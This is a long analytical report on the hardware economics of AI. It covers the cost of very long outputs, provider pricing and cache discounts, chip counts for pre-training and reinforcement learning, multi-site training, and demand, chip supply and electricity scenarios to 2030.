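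A few such requests can keep a machine occupied for a long time. Feng and colleagues sent 901 requests to the 72-billion-parameter model over 15 minutes, nine of which had answers of more than 100,000 tokens. The median completion time of the other requests rose only from 11.3 to 11.7 seconds. But the nine long ones ran for another 8,700 seconds after the others had finished, and the server's output fell from about 440 to 130 tokens per second. In practice, new requests would usually fill the empty places in the batch, but the long answers would still take up memory that other users could have used.

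If the price per output token is fixed, a provider's income from an answer grows in proportion to its length, but the cost of generating it grows faster, so beyond some length the provider loses money. Few answers come close to that length. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, 99% of answers have fewer than 1,600 tokens. In four collections of long reasoning by AI models, the 99th percentile is between 16,000 and 22,000 tokens. Some output limits are now far higher. Google Cloud, for example, allows Gemini 4 to write up to a million tokens in one answer. Since November 2026, it has charged for the tokens in answers longer than 32,000 tokens even if the request times out, provided the customer can still retrieve them.

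### What providers charge

Prices for long inputs have become flatter. Anthropic used to bill an entire request at a higher rate if its input exceeded 200,000 tokens. Willison (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had dropped this surcharge for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while OpenAI and Google still charged more for long prompts. Anthropic's *Pricing* now states that a 900,000-token request costs the same per token as a 9,000-token one.

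OpenAI may also have dropped its surcharge for long contexts. In an earlier version of its price list, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for short contexts, and $20 and $75 for long ones. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a single price for GPT-6.2 Astra, $8 for input and $40 for output, but TrustList still reports a surcharge above 272,000 tokens, so it is unclear whether one applies. The input price of Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro doubles above 200,000 tokens, but Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026) lists a single price for the newer Gemini 4 Argon, $4 for input and $20 for output from December.

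A flat price per token does not cover the extra work that Epoch AI's model predicts for long requests. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a request with 128,000 tokens of new input and 1,000 of output costs $1.06, about ten times as much as one with 8,000 tokens of input and the same output. On K2.6, the longer request needs 40 times as much hardware. Providers may use attention designs whose compute grows more slowly with input length, as DeepSeek does, or short requests may subsidise long ones. Most long requests may also come from agents, with most of their input already cached.

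Discounts for cached input have grown at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI used to charge a tenth of the normal input price for it. Anthropic now charges a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2, or $0.20 per million tokens, and OpenAI charges a twentieth for GPT-6.2 Astra, or $0.40. Storing text in the cache costs extra. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to keep it for 30 minutes and $20 for 12 hours.

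If a coding agent sends the same 600,000 tokens to GPT-6.2 Astra fifty times, the input would cost $240 without caching or any surcharge. With caching, the first request costs $6 and the other 49 cost $0.24 each, for a total of about $18. New text and output cost extra. The larger discounts are consistent with smaller caches that are cheaper to store and load, but competition for programmers as customers could also explain them.

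Prices also depend on how long a customer is willing to wait. Anthropic gives a 50% discount on requests that it can process in bulk when it chooses, which lets it use chips that would otherwise be idle outside busy hours. It charges twice the normal price for a fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast. Faster output generally requires smaller batches, so each user takes up more of the hardware. A service that promised each user much more than the 35 tokens per second in the fleet example would therefore need more GPUs for the same number of people.

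## How many accelerators training takes

Training uses hardware much like an enormous prefill does, so arithmetic speed is the main limit. The best-documented stage is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The number of accelerators needed depends on the total arithmetic and how long the developer is willing to wait.

### From tokens to chips

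The usual rule of thumb is

training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Two of the six operations belong to the forward pass, which does the same work as prefill. The other four belong to the backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate the gradient, or how a small change in each parameter would change the prediction error. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass needs two, one to calculate the gradient for that layer's parameters and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. The rule leaves out attention, which adds little computation on short texts.

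Xu and colleagues convert the total into a lower bound on the number of chips:

accelerators = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × seconds available).

Xu and colleagues assume that the chips reach 40% of their 16-bit peak and that the run lasts 60 days. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under these assumptions, the bound is 18,478 H100s, and Meta reports using more than 16,000. Xu and colleagues treat the comparison as a check on the order of magnitude, not a reconstruction of Meta's run.

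The number of chips also depends on their type. By the same calculation, the Llama run would take 8,125 of Nvidia's B200s, 23,438 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs or 39,829 of Google's older TPU v5p chips.

Llama is a dense model, and the rule might work less well for a mixture of experts, where chips spend more time sending tokens to each other. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. For that run, the rule gives a bound of about 1,600 H100s for 60 days. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links but the same arithmetic speed, for a little under two months. The estimate is about a fifth too low, which is accurate enough for comparing runs that differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

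### A trillion parameters on a few thousand chips

One H100 working at 40% of its peak for 60 days performs about 2.05 × 10²¹ FLOP. The last column of the table is each run's total divided by this number. The settings for the three newer models come from *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot AI's first trillion-parameter model, and from *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | H100s for 60 days |
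|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1,450 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,100 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 4,700 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 18,500 |

(V4.1-Flash uses only 8 billion parameters per token in prefill, but in training every token has to pass through all 40 layers, so the table counts 16 billion.)

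DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but needs a quarter as many chips to train. If all 1.6 trillion parameters were active for every token, the same run would take about 154,000 H100s. So a model with a trillion total parameters does not necessarily need tens of thousands of accelerators. On these assumptions, Kimi K2 needed fewer than 2,000.

Total parameters determine how much memory the run needs. Training takes much more memory per parameter than answering requests, because the chips also store a more precise copy of each parameter, its gradient, and the running averages the optimizer uses to decide how far to change it. Xu and colleagues allow 16 bytes per parameter for all of this, which puts the minimum for Llama 3.1 405B at 102 H100s. At the same rate, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need 400 and Kimi K3 about 700, before counting the intermediate results the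 backward pass requires. A developer with only 400 H100s could in principle train V4-Pro, but it would take almost two years.

The calculation can't be completed for Kimi K3 because Kimi has not published the number of training tokens, chips or GPU-hours. Each trillion training tokens would take 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 300 H100s running for 60 days. If Kimi trained K3 on as much text as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, a 60-day run would need about 10,000 H100s. If it used as much as DeepSeek did for V4.1-Flash, the run would need about 13,700.

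For comparison, Bloomberg reported, according to The Next Web, that Moonshot AI trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud. Several of Bloomberg's sources said they were H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the deal. In 60 days at 40% of peak, 20,000 H200s could process about 66 trillion tokens, considerably more than either DeepSeek model used. Pre-training may have taken only a month or so, or run well below 40% of peak. The same chips may also have handled experiments and the later stages of training. 20,000 is therefore an upper estimate of what K3's pre-training needed at this pace, and probably a generous one.

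A FLOP total is also an uncertain guide to what a model can do. Kimi puts K3's overall scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of K2, because of changes in the model's design, data and training recipe. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash took less than half as much pre-training computation as its V4-Pro, not counting attention. Before either model was trained as an assistant, V4.1-Flash still scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning (74.1 against 73.5), and on HumanEval, a coding test (79.4 against 76.8). It scored much lower on SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of obscure facts (42.3 against 55.2), presumably because it has a third as many parameters to store them in.

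### The largest runs and clusters

Leading closed models take far more computation to train than the open ones in the table. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 49,000 H100s for 60 days at 40% of peak throughput. In Epoch AI's data on notable models, the first to pass that level was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Extrapolating the trend gives about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed the training run for Grok 4, also from xAI, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 50 times the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A run of Grok 4's size would occupy about 244,000 H100s for 60 days, or half as many for 120 days.

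These estimates vary greatly in quality. Epoch AI labels its figure for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as high-precision because it comes from the model's parameter count and the size of its dataset. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI had only Anthropic's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", from which it inferred 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. It labels its figure for Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as speculative. That figure relies on judgments that Opus 4 was probably larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might be on the scale of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3.

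| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Epoch AI's label | H100s for 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | high-precision | 12,000 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | low-precision | 17,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 24,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 73,000 |

All four models are old by now. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of four to six). At that rate, the largest run would pass 10²⁷ FLOP about five months after Grok 4. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish totals for their current models, so it is hard to say how far past 10²⁷ FLOP they are.

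Even if the total compute were known, the number of chips would still depend on the type of chip, the numerical precision and the length of the run. On the assumptions used so far, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 490,000 H100s or 214,000 B200s. Doing the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers doubles the B200's peak speed, and if the chips still reach 40% of that peak, the number falls to 107,000. Extending the run to 120 days halves it again to 54,000, about a ninth of the H100 figure. No plausible choice of chip, precision and duration brings the number down to a few thousand, so the second step of the argument, that training takes tens of thousands of accelerators, holds for runs of this size.

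Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer who spends too long on one run misses the better chips and methods that arrive in the meantime. If runs stop getting longer, developers will need more chips to keep training computation growing at the same rate, or growth will slow after 2027.

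The largest clusters have grown as training runs have grown. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data center in November 2026. Huawei's center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI's posts, lists three other sites that set single-location records in quick succession: Colossus 1, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, and Meta's Prometheus. Epoch AI expects no site to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

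A cluster's size limits how large a run it can host, but the owner may divide it among many jobs. Developers also need chips for research experiments and for serving customers, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) makes separate estimates for research, training and inference at five leading developers.

### Training on long texts

A model has to be trained on long texts to use a long context well. Developers usually leave this until late in pre-training, because short texts take less computation per token. DeepSeek began training V4-Pro on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then lengthened them to 16,000, 64,000 and finally a million.

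Long texts take extra computation because of attention, which the six-FLOP rule leaves out. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, with standard attention in every layer, a million-token text takes about five times as much computation for attention as for the weights. The backward pass roughly triples both, so the ratio stays the same in training. If a quarter of the training tokens came in texts of that length, the run's total computation would more than double. With V4-Pro's compressed attention, a million-token text takes about as much computation for attention as for the weights, so the same quarter would add only about 25%.

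DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on million-token sequences for about the last quarter of the run, after 34 trillion of the 45 trillion training tokens. By the same kind of estimate, the longer sequences added less than a tenth to the run's total compute. The true increase may be smaller, because a million-token sequence often contains many separate documents. The software blocks attention between them, so most tokens can attend to far fewer than a million earlier tokens.

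DeepSeek also changed how it introduces sparse attention. V4-Flash trained on its first trillion tokens with dense attention, in which every token attends to all the entries available to it. DeepSeek switched to sparse attention when the sequences reached 64,000 tokens, after a short stage to train the indexer that selects the entries. V4-Pro had a longer dense stage. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the beginning, on sequences of 64,000 tokens, so the model saw fairly long texts throughout without the computation that full attention would require.

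Training on long texts also takes a lot of memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations. For V4-Pro, storing just one list of 7,168 16-bit numbers per token for a million-token text takes 14 gigabytes in each layer, or about 870 gigabytes across all 61 layers. This is more than ten H100s can hold, and a real run has to store more. The software can discard some activations and recompute them when needed. For K3, Kimi uses a program to choose whether to keep each set of activations on the GPU, move it to ordinary memory, compress it to 8 bits or recompute it.

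The main remedy is context parallelism, which splits one text among several chips, as Meta did for its million-token prefill. It also keeps all the chips busy when a batch has fewer texts than chips. V4-Pro's largest batch is 94.4 million tokens, which is only about 94 texts of a million tokens each. If 4,700 chips share the work, about 50 have to work on each text.

Compressed attention complicates the split because a block of 4 or 128 tokens that the model merges into one entry may start on one chip and end on the next. In DeepSeek's method, each chip sends its last few uncompressed entries to the next chip, which can then complete the block. All the chips then exchange their compressed entries, so that each has the full set. For a million tokens, the entries of one four-to-one layer take up about 256 megabytes at 16 bits per number, compared with 4 gigabytes for the keys and values in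 one layer of Llama 3.1 405B.

Kimi Delta Attention needs even less communication. Each chip processes its own part of the text and produces a fixed-size summary. The chips can exchange these summaries instead of the longer lists of keys and values, which only K3's full-attention layers still have to exchange.

### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning to make a model better at tasks such as fixing software. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. Much of this stage's computation is therefore ordinary text generation, which has the same bottlenecks as serving users.

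Generation can take more chip time than learning, even though it takes fewer operations. Each token takes two operations per active parameter to generate and another six to learn from, but generation uses the chips much less efficiently. As an illustration, if the chips reach 40% of peak throughput when learning and 5% when generating, generation takes nearly three quarters of the chip time. The actual share varies with the batch size and the length of the attempts.

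Generation takes more compute than learning for other reasons too. Agents read a lot of tool output, such as error messages and web pages, which the model has to prefill. DeepSeek also trained V4.1-Flash to follow a setting that controls how thoroughly it reasons. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers at each of several effort levels, and training compared only answers at the same level.

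Producing the tasks also takes computation. For coding, DeepSeek has one agent choose a starting point in a real software project and design the task, and another set up the working environment. Several more agents attempt the task, and an inspection agent reviews the environment and the attempts. If it finds a flaw, a repair agent fixes it and the task goes through the checks again.

Attempts also differ greatly in length. An attempt of 500,000 tokens takes almost an hour and a half at 100 tokens per second, while others in the same batch may finish in minutes. Waiting for the slowest would leave most of the hardware idle, so DeepSeek keeps a set number of attempts in progress, starting new ones as others finish. Generation and training take turns on the same GPUs.

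The agents also need other hardware. Each attempt runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can execute programs without affecting anything else. DeepSeek needed millions of sandboxes at once for V4.1-Flash and fits more than 2,500 on one machine, so a million occupy about 400 machines outside its GPU pool. Kimi created 51.2 million sandboxes during K3's training and evaluation, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Kimi's software can save a sandbox's state in 133 milliseconds and restore it in 49, so a long task can pause and resume.

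Reinforcement learning often consists of several runs. Kimi trained nine "teacher" models, one for each combination of three subject areas (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to reproduce what they had learned. DeepSeek used a similar method for V4, with a separate specialist for each area. In the last stage, the combined model generates text and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists assign to each next token. This stage requires compute both to generate more text and to run the specialists.

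All of this is in addition to the pre-training totals in the first table. If V4-Pro generated a trillion tokens in reinforcement learning and learned from all of them, the FLOP for its weights would add about 4% to the pre-training total, but chip time could increase by several times that percentage. DeepSeek found that V4.1-Flash kept improving on coding tasks as more computation went into this stage, which is a good reason to expect the stage to grow.

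### Whether a run has to be in one place

If a developer can split a large training run among several smaller sites, each site is easier to power and may be harder for outsiders to notice. Whether this works depends on how much data the sites have to exchange, and how quickly.

Most large runs use data parallelism, in which groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different parts of the batch, then average their gradients before updating the parameters. Meta used groups of 128 H100s for much of Llama 3.1 405B's pre-training. Xu and colleagues' estimate of 18,478 chips works out to 145 such groups. Chips within a group need fast links with very short delays, as they do when answering requests. Groups communicate only to combine gradients, so the natural way to divide a run between sites is to keep each group at one site.

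DeepSeek-V4-Pro's settings can be used to estimate the bandwidth needed to split training between two sites. A batch of 94.4 million tokens keeps 4,700 H100s busy for about 15 seconds. At 16 bits per number, the gradient for all 1.6 trillion parameters is 3.2 terabytes. If each site processes half the batch, it has to send about that much data to the other for every batch. Spread over the full 15 seconds, this takes 1.7 terabits per second in each direction. Sending the data in a tenth of that time, so that the chips hardly have to wait, would take 17 terabits per second.

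That is a lot for an ordinary internet connection, but one pair of optical fibres with modern equipment can carry tens of terabits per second. It is also very little compared with the bandwidth inside the data centers, where 4,700 chips at the usual 50 gigabytes per second each have a combined 1,900 terabits per second. Ten times as many chips would finish the same batch in 1.5 seconds, so they would need a connection ten times as fast unless the developer also used larger batches.

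Distance matters less for data parallelism. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, a delay that is negligible over a 15-second batch but would be far too long for tensor parallelism.

The largest developers have already split runs this way. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its most capable model of 2023, across several data centers, using data parallelism between large groups of TPUs. OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, across several data centers. In November 2025 Microsoft announced a dedicated network between its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta to let them work on the same training job. All three companies can afford private fibre networks, and each of their sites is very large, so these cases do not show that a developer could do the same with many small, inconspicuous sites.

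Low-communication methods might make that possible. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps without contacting the others. The sites then average their parameter changes, use the average to update a shared copy, and start again from that copy. With eight groups of chips, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. A reduction of that size would cut the bandwidth needed in the V4-Pro example from 1.7 terabits per second to about 3.5 gigabits per second, which many office buildings could get.

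But the evidence for this comes from much smaller models. The original DiLoCo experiments used models of up to 400 million parameters. In late 2024, Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens with computers on three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/160 of V4-Pro's total. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and it is uncertain how much this would harm a model with trillions of parameters and hundreds of experts in each layer. Each site also needs enough memory for a full copy of the model in training, which for V4-Pro means roughly 400 H100s. The method could therefore divide a run among sites with a few hundred or a few thousand chips each, but not among home computers.

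Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because sites that only generate attempts don't need to exchange gradients. They need a recent copy of the weights and send back the finished text, which is tiny by comparison. V4-Pro's 900 gigabytes of 4-bit weights would take 72 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. The attempts would come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which asynchronous training already has to handle.

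Specialist models can train in different places, with no communication between them until the end. DeepSeek also merged the parameters of V4.1-Flash models from different reinforcement-learning runs, started new runs from the result, and saw further gains. It describes this as a practical way to combine the computation of parallel runs. The method does not require those runs to be in the same building.

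## How demand and supply may grow to 2030

The number of accelerators that AI services will need depends on four quantities that multiply:

accelerators = simultaneous sessions × tokens per second in each session × work per token ÷ work per second of each accelerator.

A session is one running exchange between a model and a person or agent. The work per token depends on the model and how much context it uses for that token. The factors that determine compute demand multiply, so growth in two of them at once has a large effect. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing power, says in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, they need close to a hundred times as much compute.

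### Users, and tokens per user

The number of users is growing fairly slowly. Google's Gemini app grew from 650 million to a billion monthly users in a year, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled.

Each user's consumption is growing much faster, mainly because agents need far more tokens than chats do. NVIDIA, citing OpenRouter's data, says programming rose from 11% to about half of AI queries within a year. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), long agent sessions now dominate production services' traffic. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). That rate can't last long, because it would multiply their use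 by about 4,000 in a year.

Epoch AI estimated the combined growth in users and tokens per user from the number of tokens Google processes and from an estimate for all providers by the newsletter Exponential View. Both measures have grown about tenfold a year, and the estimate for all providers reached about 5 billion tokens per second in early 2026, most of them presumably input. If the number of users grew 1.5- to 2-fold a year, tokens per user must have grown five- to sevenfold a year.

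These are imperfect proxies for demand. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small models, such as those that might summarise search results. Falling prices also encouraged use over the same period. A more recent figure suggests slower growth. Rijo reports that traffic through Google's API, which programmers use, rose 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. At that rate it would grow 3.8-fold in a year, though the API carries only part of Google's traffic.

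Demand for tokens could still grow a lot. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI calculates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The world's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce about 500 million a second with 128,000-token inputs.

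### The gap between demand and supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a fixed model at a fixed context length was growing 3.4-fold a year. Memory bandwidth was growing faster, at 4.1-fold, but arithmetic speed sets the limit in the long run. If demand grows tenfold, efficiency has to improve by

10 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 2.9 times a year

to close the gap. Efficiency here means everything that reduces the work per token, such as smaller models, better attention designs and better software.

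Newer data change both sides of this calculation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. By Epoch AI's figures, the total stock has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but its growth will slow to 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at that rate.

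On the other hand, new chips are better suited to running agents than their arithmetic speed suggests. An index that Li (2026) describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* also takes account of memory and the links between chips. Combining it with sales data, Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. At that rate, efficiency would have to improve only 2.2-fold a year. (NVIDIA advertises up to 50 times better performance on agent work for the GB300 than for the H100's generation, but "up to" means the most favourable setting.)

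Measured efficiency gains are larger than either requirement. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Prices measure efficiency only indirectly, but the architecture of recent models also suggests large gains. Before assistant training, V4.1-Flash roughly matches V4-Pro except in recalling obscure facts, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. V4.1-Flash uses a sixth as many active parameters per input token, although both models were released in the same year.

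The gap would therefore close easily if people kept using AI at a fixed level of performance, but many switch to the best model available. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the hardware that chipmakers can build from 2025 to 2027. That hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With today's most capable models, it could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, which is equivalent to 33 to 170 million agents running day and night. So the choice of model changes the number of agents by a factor of 11 to 57, a larger change than several years of growth in chip supply would bring.

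Efficiency gains also increase demand, because cheaper tokens make new uses worthwhile. Part of the tenfold growth therefore comes from the same gains that are expected to offset it.

### Context windows since 2023

Longer contexts could raise the compute needed per token. From mid-2023 to mid-2025, the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4 accepted 32,000 tokens in June 2023, Claude 2.1 accepted 200,000 that November, and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 2 million by May 2024. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout with a stated window of 10 million tokens.

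Since then the growth has stopped. If windows had kept growing 30-fold a year from Gemini 1.5 Pro's 2 million tokens, they would have reached about 10 billion by November 2026. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google launched that month, accepts one million, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). *Large Context Window AI Models*, an automatically updated list, includes 196 models that accept at least a million tokens, but the longest window is the 2 million of xAI's Grok 4.20. Llama 4 Scout is listed at 1.3 million, probably because the services that host it offer less than Meta's maximum.

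Most requests use only a small part of the context window. Epoch AI cites OpenRouter data in which the average query has about 6,000 input tokens, or 0.6% of a million-token window. The 25,000 typical of coding agents would fill 2.5%. Some sessions reach several hundred thousand tokens, and the benchmark that Quilici and colleagues built to imitate coding agents goes up to a million, with over 95% of the cache reused.

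The length that models could use well grew even faster than the window, at least until mid-2025. Epoch AI estimated the input length up to which a model stays at least 80% accurate on two long-context benchmarks. For Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024 it was about 7,000 tokens, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 about 880,000. For Llama 4 Scout it was under 500, despite the window of 10 million. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models of that period and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. (Chroma sells retrieval software, an alternative to long contexts.)

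Cost initially limited the length of context windows. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that accepted 10 million tokens but did not release it because it was too expensive to run. Memory is less of an obstacle now. At 890 bytes per token, V4.1-Flash would need 8.9 gigabytes of cache for 10 million tokens. For 10 billion tokens it would need 8.9 terabytes, which is less than half of a GB300 rack's memory.

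The computation required would still rule out a window of 10 billion tokens, because the indexers' work grows with the square of the length. Filling such a window would take between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, while pre-training the whole model took about 4.3 × 10²⁴. A window of 10 million tokens would be practical for some uses, yet DeepSeek stopped at one million, which suggests that quality, training cost or a lack of demand now matters more than the size of the cache.

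### Reasons for longer contexts, and substitutes

The strongest argument for longer contexts is that they could let an agent work for weeks and learn on the job. Epoch AI calculates how much of a computer user's activity fits in a context window if the model sees two screenshots per second at 250 tokens each. A million tokens cover about half an hour, 10 million nearly six hours, and 10 billion about eight months. Text takes far fewer tokens. If a person reads and thinks about 100,000 tokens of text a day, a year takes roughly 35 million tokens. A model with that history in its context could look up how it solved a similar problem months earlier, or which of its mistakes a colleague corrected.

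Large software projects are a simpler case. At about ten tokens per line of code, a million-token window holds 100,000 lines, and many companies have projects several times that size. AI developers could also use longer contexts in reinforcement learning, to train models on tasks that take weeks. But experiments on such tasks would also take weeks, which would slow research.

There are several ways to get some of these benefits with a short context:

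- **Summaries.** In the tests by Kimi and by Belcak and colleagues, continuing from a summary usually worked about as well as keeping the full history. It fails when a detail that looked unimportant turns out to matter later.
- **Retrieval.** Searching stored documents for the relevant passages is cheap, but the search may miss something, and some questions depend on the whole text.
- **Several agents.** Ten agents that each read 100,000 tokens do a tenth of the attention work of one agent that reads a million, if the model uses standard attention. But they also have to read the same instructions and one another's reports, so the total number of tokens may rise.
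- **Learning after deployment.** The model's parameters change as it works. Learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it, but what the model has learned takes up no space in the cache. The drawback is that users with different parameters can't share each read of the weights in a batch, unless the differences are small.

Developers can also combine these methods with long context windows. Epoch AI suggests that a model could use idle time to process its recent experience and store the result as a dense, specially trained KV cache, which might preserve more than a written summary.

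Demand over the next few years will probably grow more from extra sessions and tokens than from windows longer than a million tokens, because the substitutes work fairly well and most requests are far shorter than the window. Average contexts can still get longer within the existing window. By Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6, going from 8,000 to 25,000 input tokens cuts the same chips' output to less than a third.

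### Memory chips and electricity

HBM limits how many accelerators the industry can make, so Li and Bye base their projection on HBM shipments up to 2027. According to Heim, memory manufacturers want to produce more but lack clean-room space, the dust-free halls in which chips are made. Only a few companies can build such factories, and all of them were fully booked in spring 2026. A smaller KV cache saves some HBM, but the weights still have to fit in it.

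Money is a weaker constraint so far. Epoch AI's June 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* projects that the largest cloud companies' capital spending will rise from $770 billion in 2026 to over $1 trillion in 2027. If spending rises only about 30%, each dollar must buy almost twice as much computing power as the year before for new computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Growth in computing power had not clearly slowed by autumn 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter to the next, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

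Electricity may become the tighter limit towards 2030. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's stock of AI compute in January 2026 at over 15 million H100-equivalents, which need over 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 10 million were added that year. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock will reach roughly 100 million at the start of 2028 and 650 million at the start of 2030.

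The power needed grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025 while its compute grew about fourfold, so its compute per watt rose by about a third. If the world's stock of compute becomes more efficient at that rate every year, it will need about 38 gigawatts at the start of 2028 and 140 at the start of 2030.

The 2028 figure looks feasible. Anthropic projected in 2025 that the US alone would need at least 50 gigawatts for AI by 2028. The 2030 figure does not fit the International Energy Agency's projection that the electricity use of all data centers will double by 2030. In its November 2026 outlook, the agency expects data centers to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts for all uses, including AI. Either the agency's projection is too low, chips will improve faster, or the growth in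 new computing power will slow before 2030.

Building power plants and getting permits takes time. Heim says gas-turbine makers can't suddenly multiply their output after a decade of flat sales. Local opposition may cause further delays. *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026) reports a SemiAnalysis finding that 13 states have 70% of the US data-center capacity planned for 2028. Ten of those states elected governors in November 2026, and nine candidates for governor wanted to pause new data centers.

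### Two scenarios for 2028

Both scenarios start from the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 and run for two years. They assume that token use grows tenfold a year, that research and training keep their share of the chips, and that output per H100-equivalent on agent work rises 1.8-fold a year, the ratio between Li's two growth rates. They differ only in the work per token. It falls 2.2-fold a year in the first scenario and stays the same in the second, where users' move to larger models and longer contexts offsets all the efficiency gains.

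| At the start of 2028 | Efficiency keeps pace | Efficiency does not keep pace |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed, compared with early 2026 | 100 times as many | 100 times as many |
| Output per H100-equivalent | 3.1 times as high | 3.1 times as high |
| Work per token | 4.7 times lower | unchanged |
| H100-equivalents needed | 100 million | 480 million |
| The same number in GB300s | 40 million | 190 million |
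| Power needed | 38 gigawatts | 180 gigawatts |

The projected supply is about 100 million H100-equivalents, enough for the first scenario but only a fifth of what the second needs. With Epoch AI's rates from May, the first scenario would need about 170 million, more than the projected supply. In the second scenario, providers would have to raise prices or ration use until demand fell to what they could serve.

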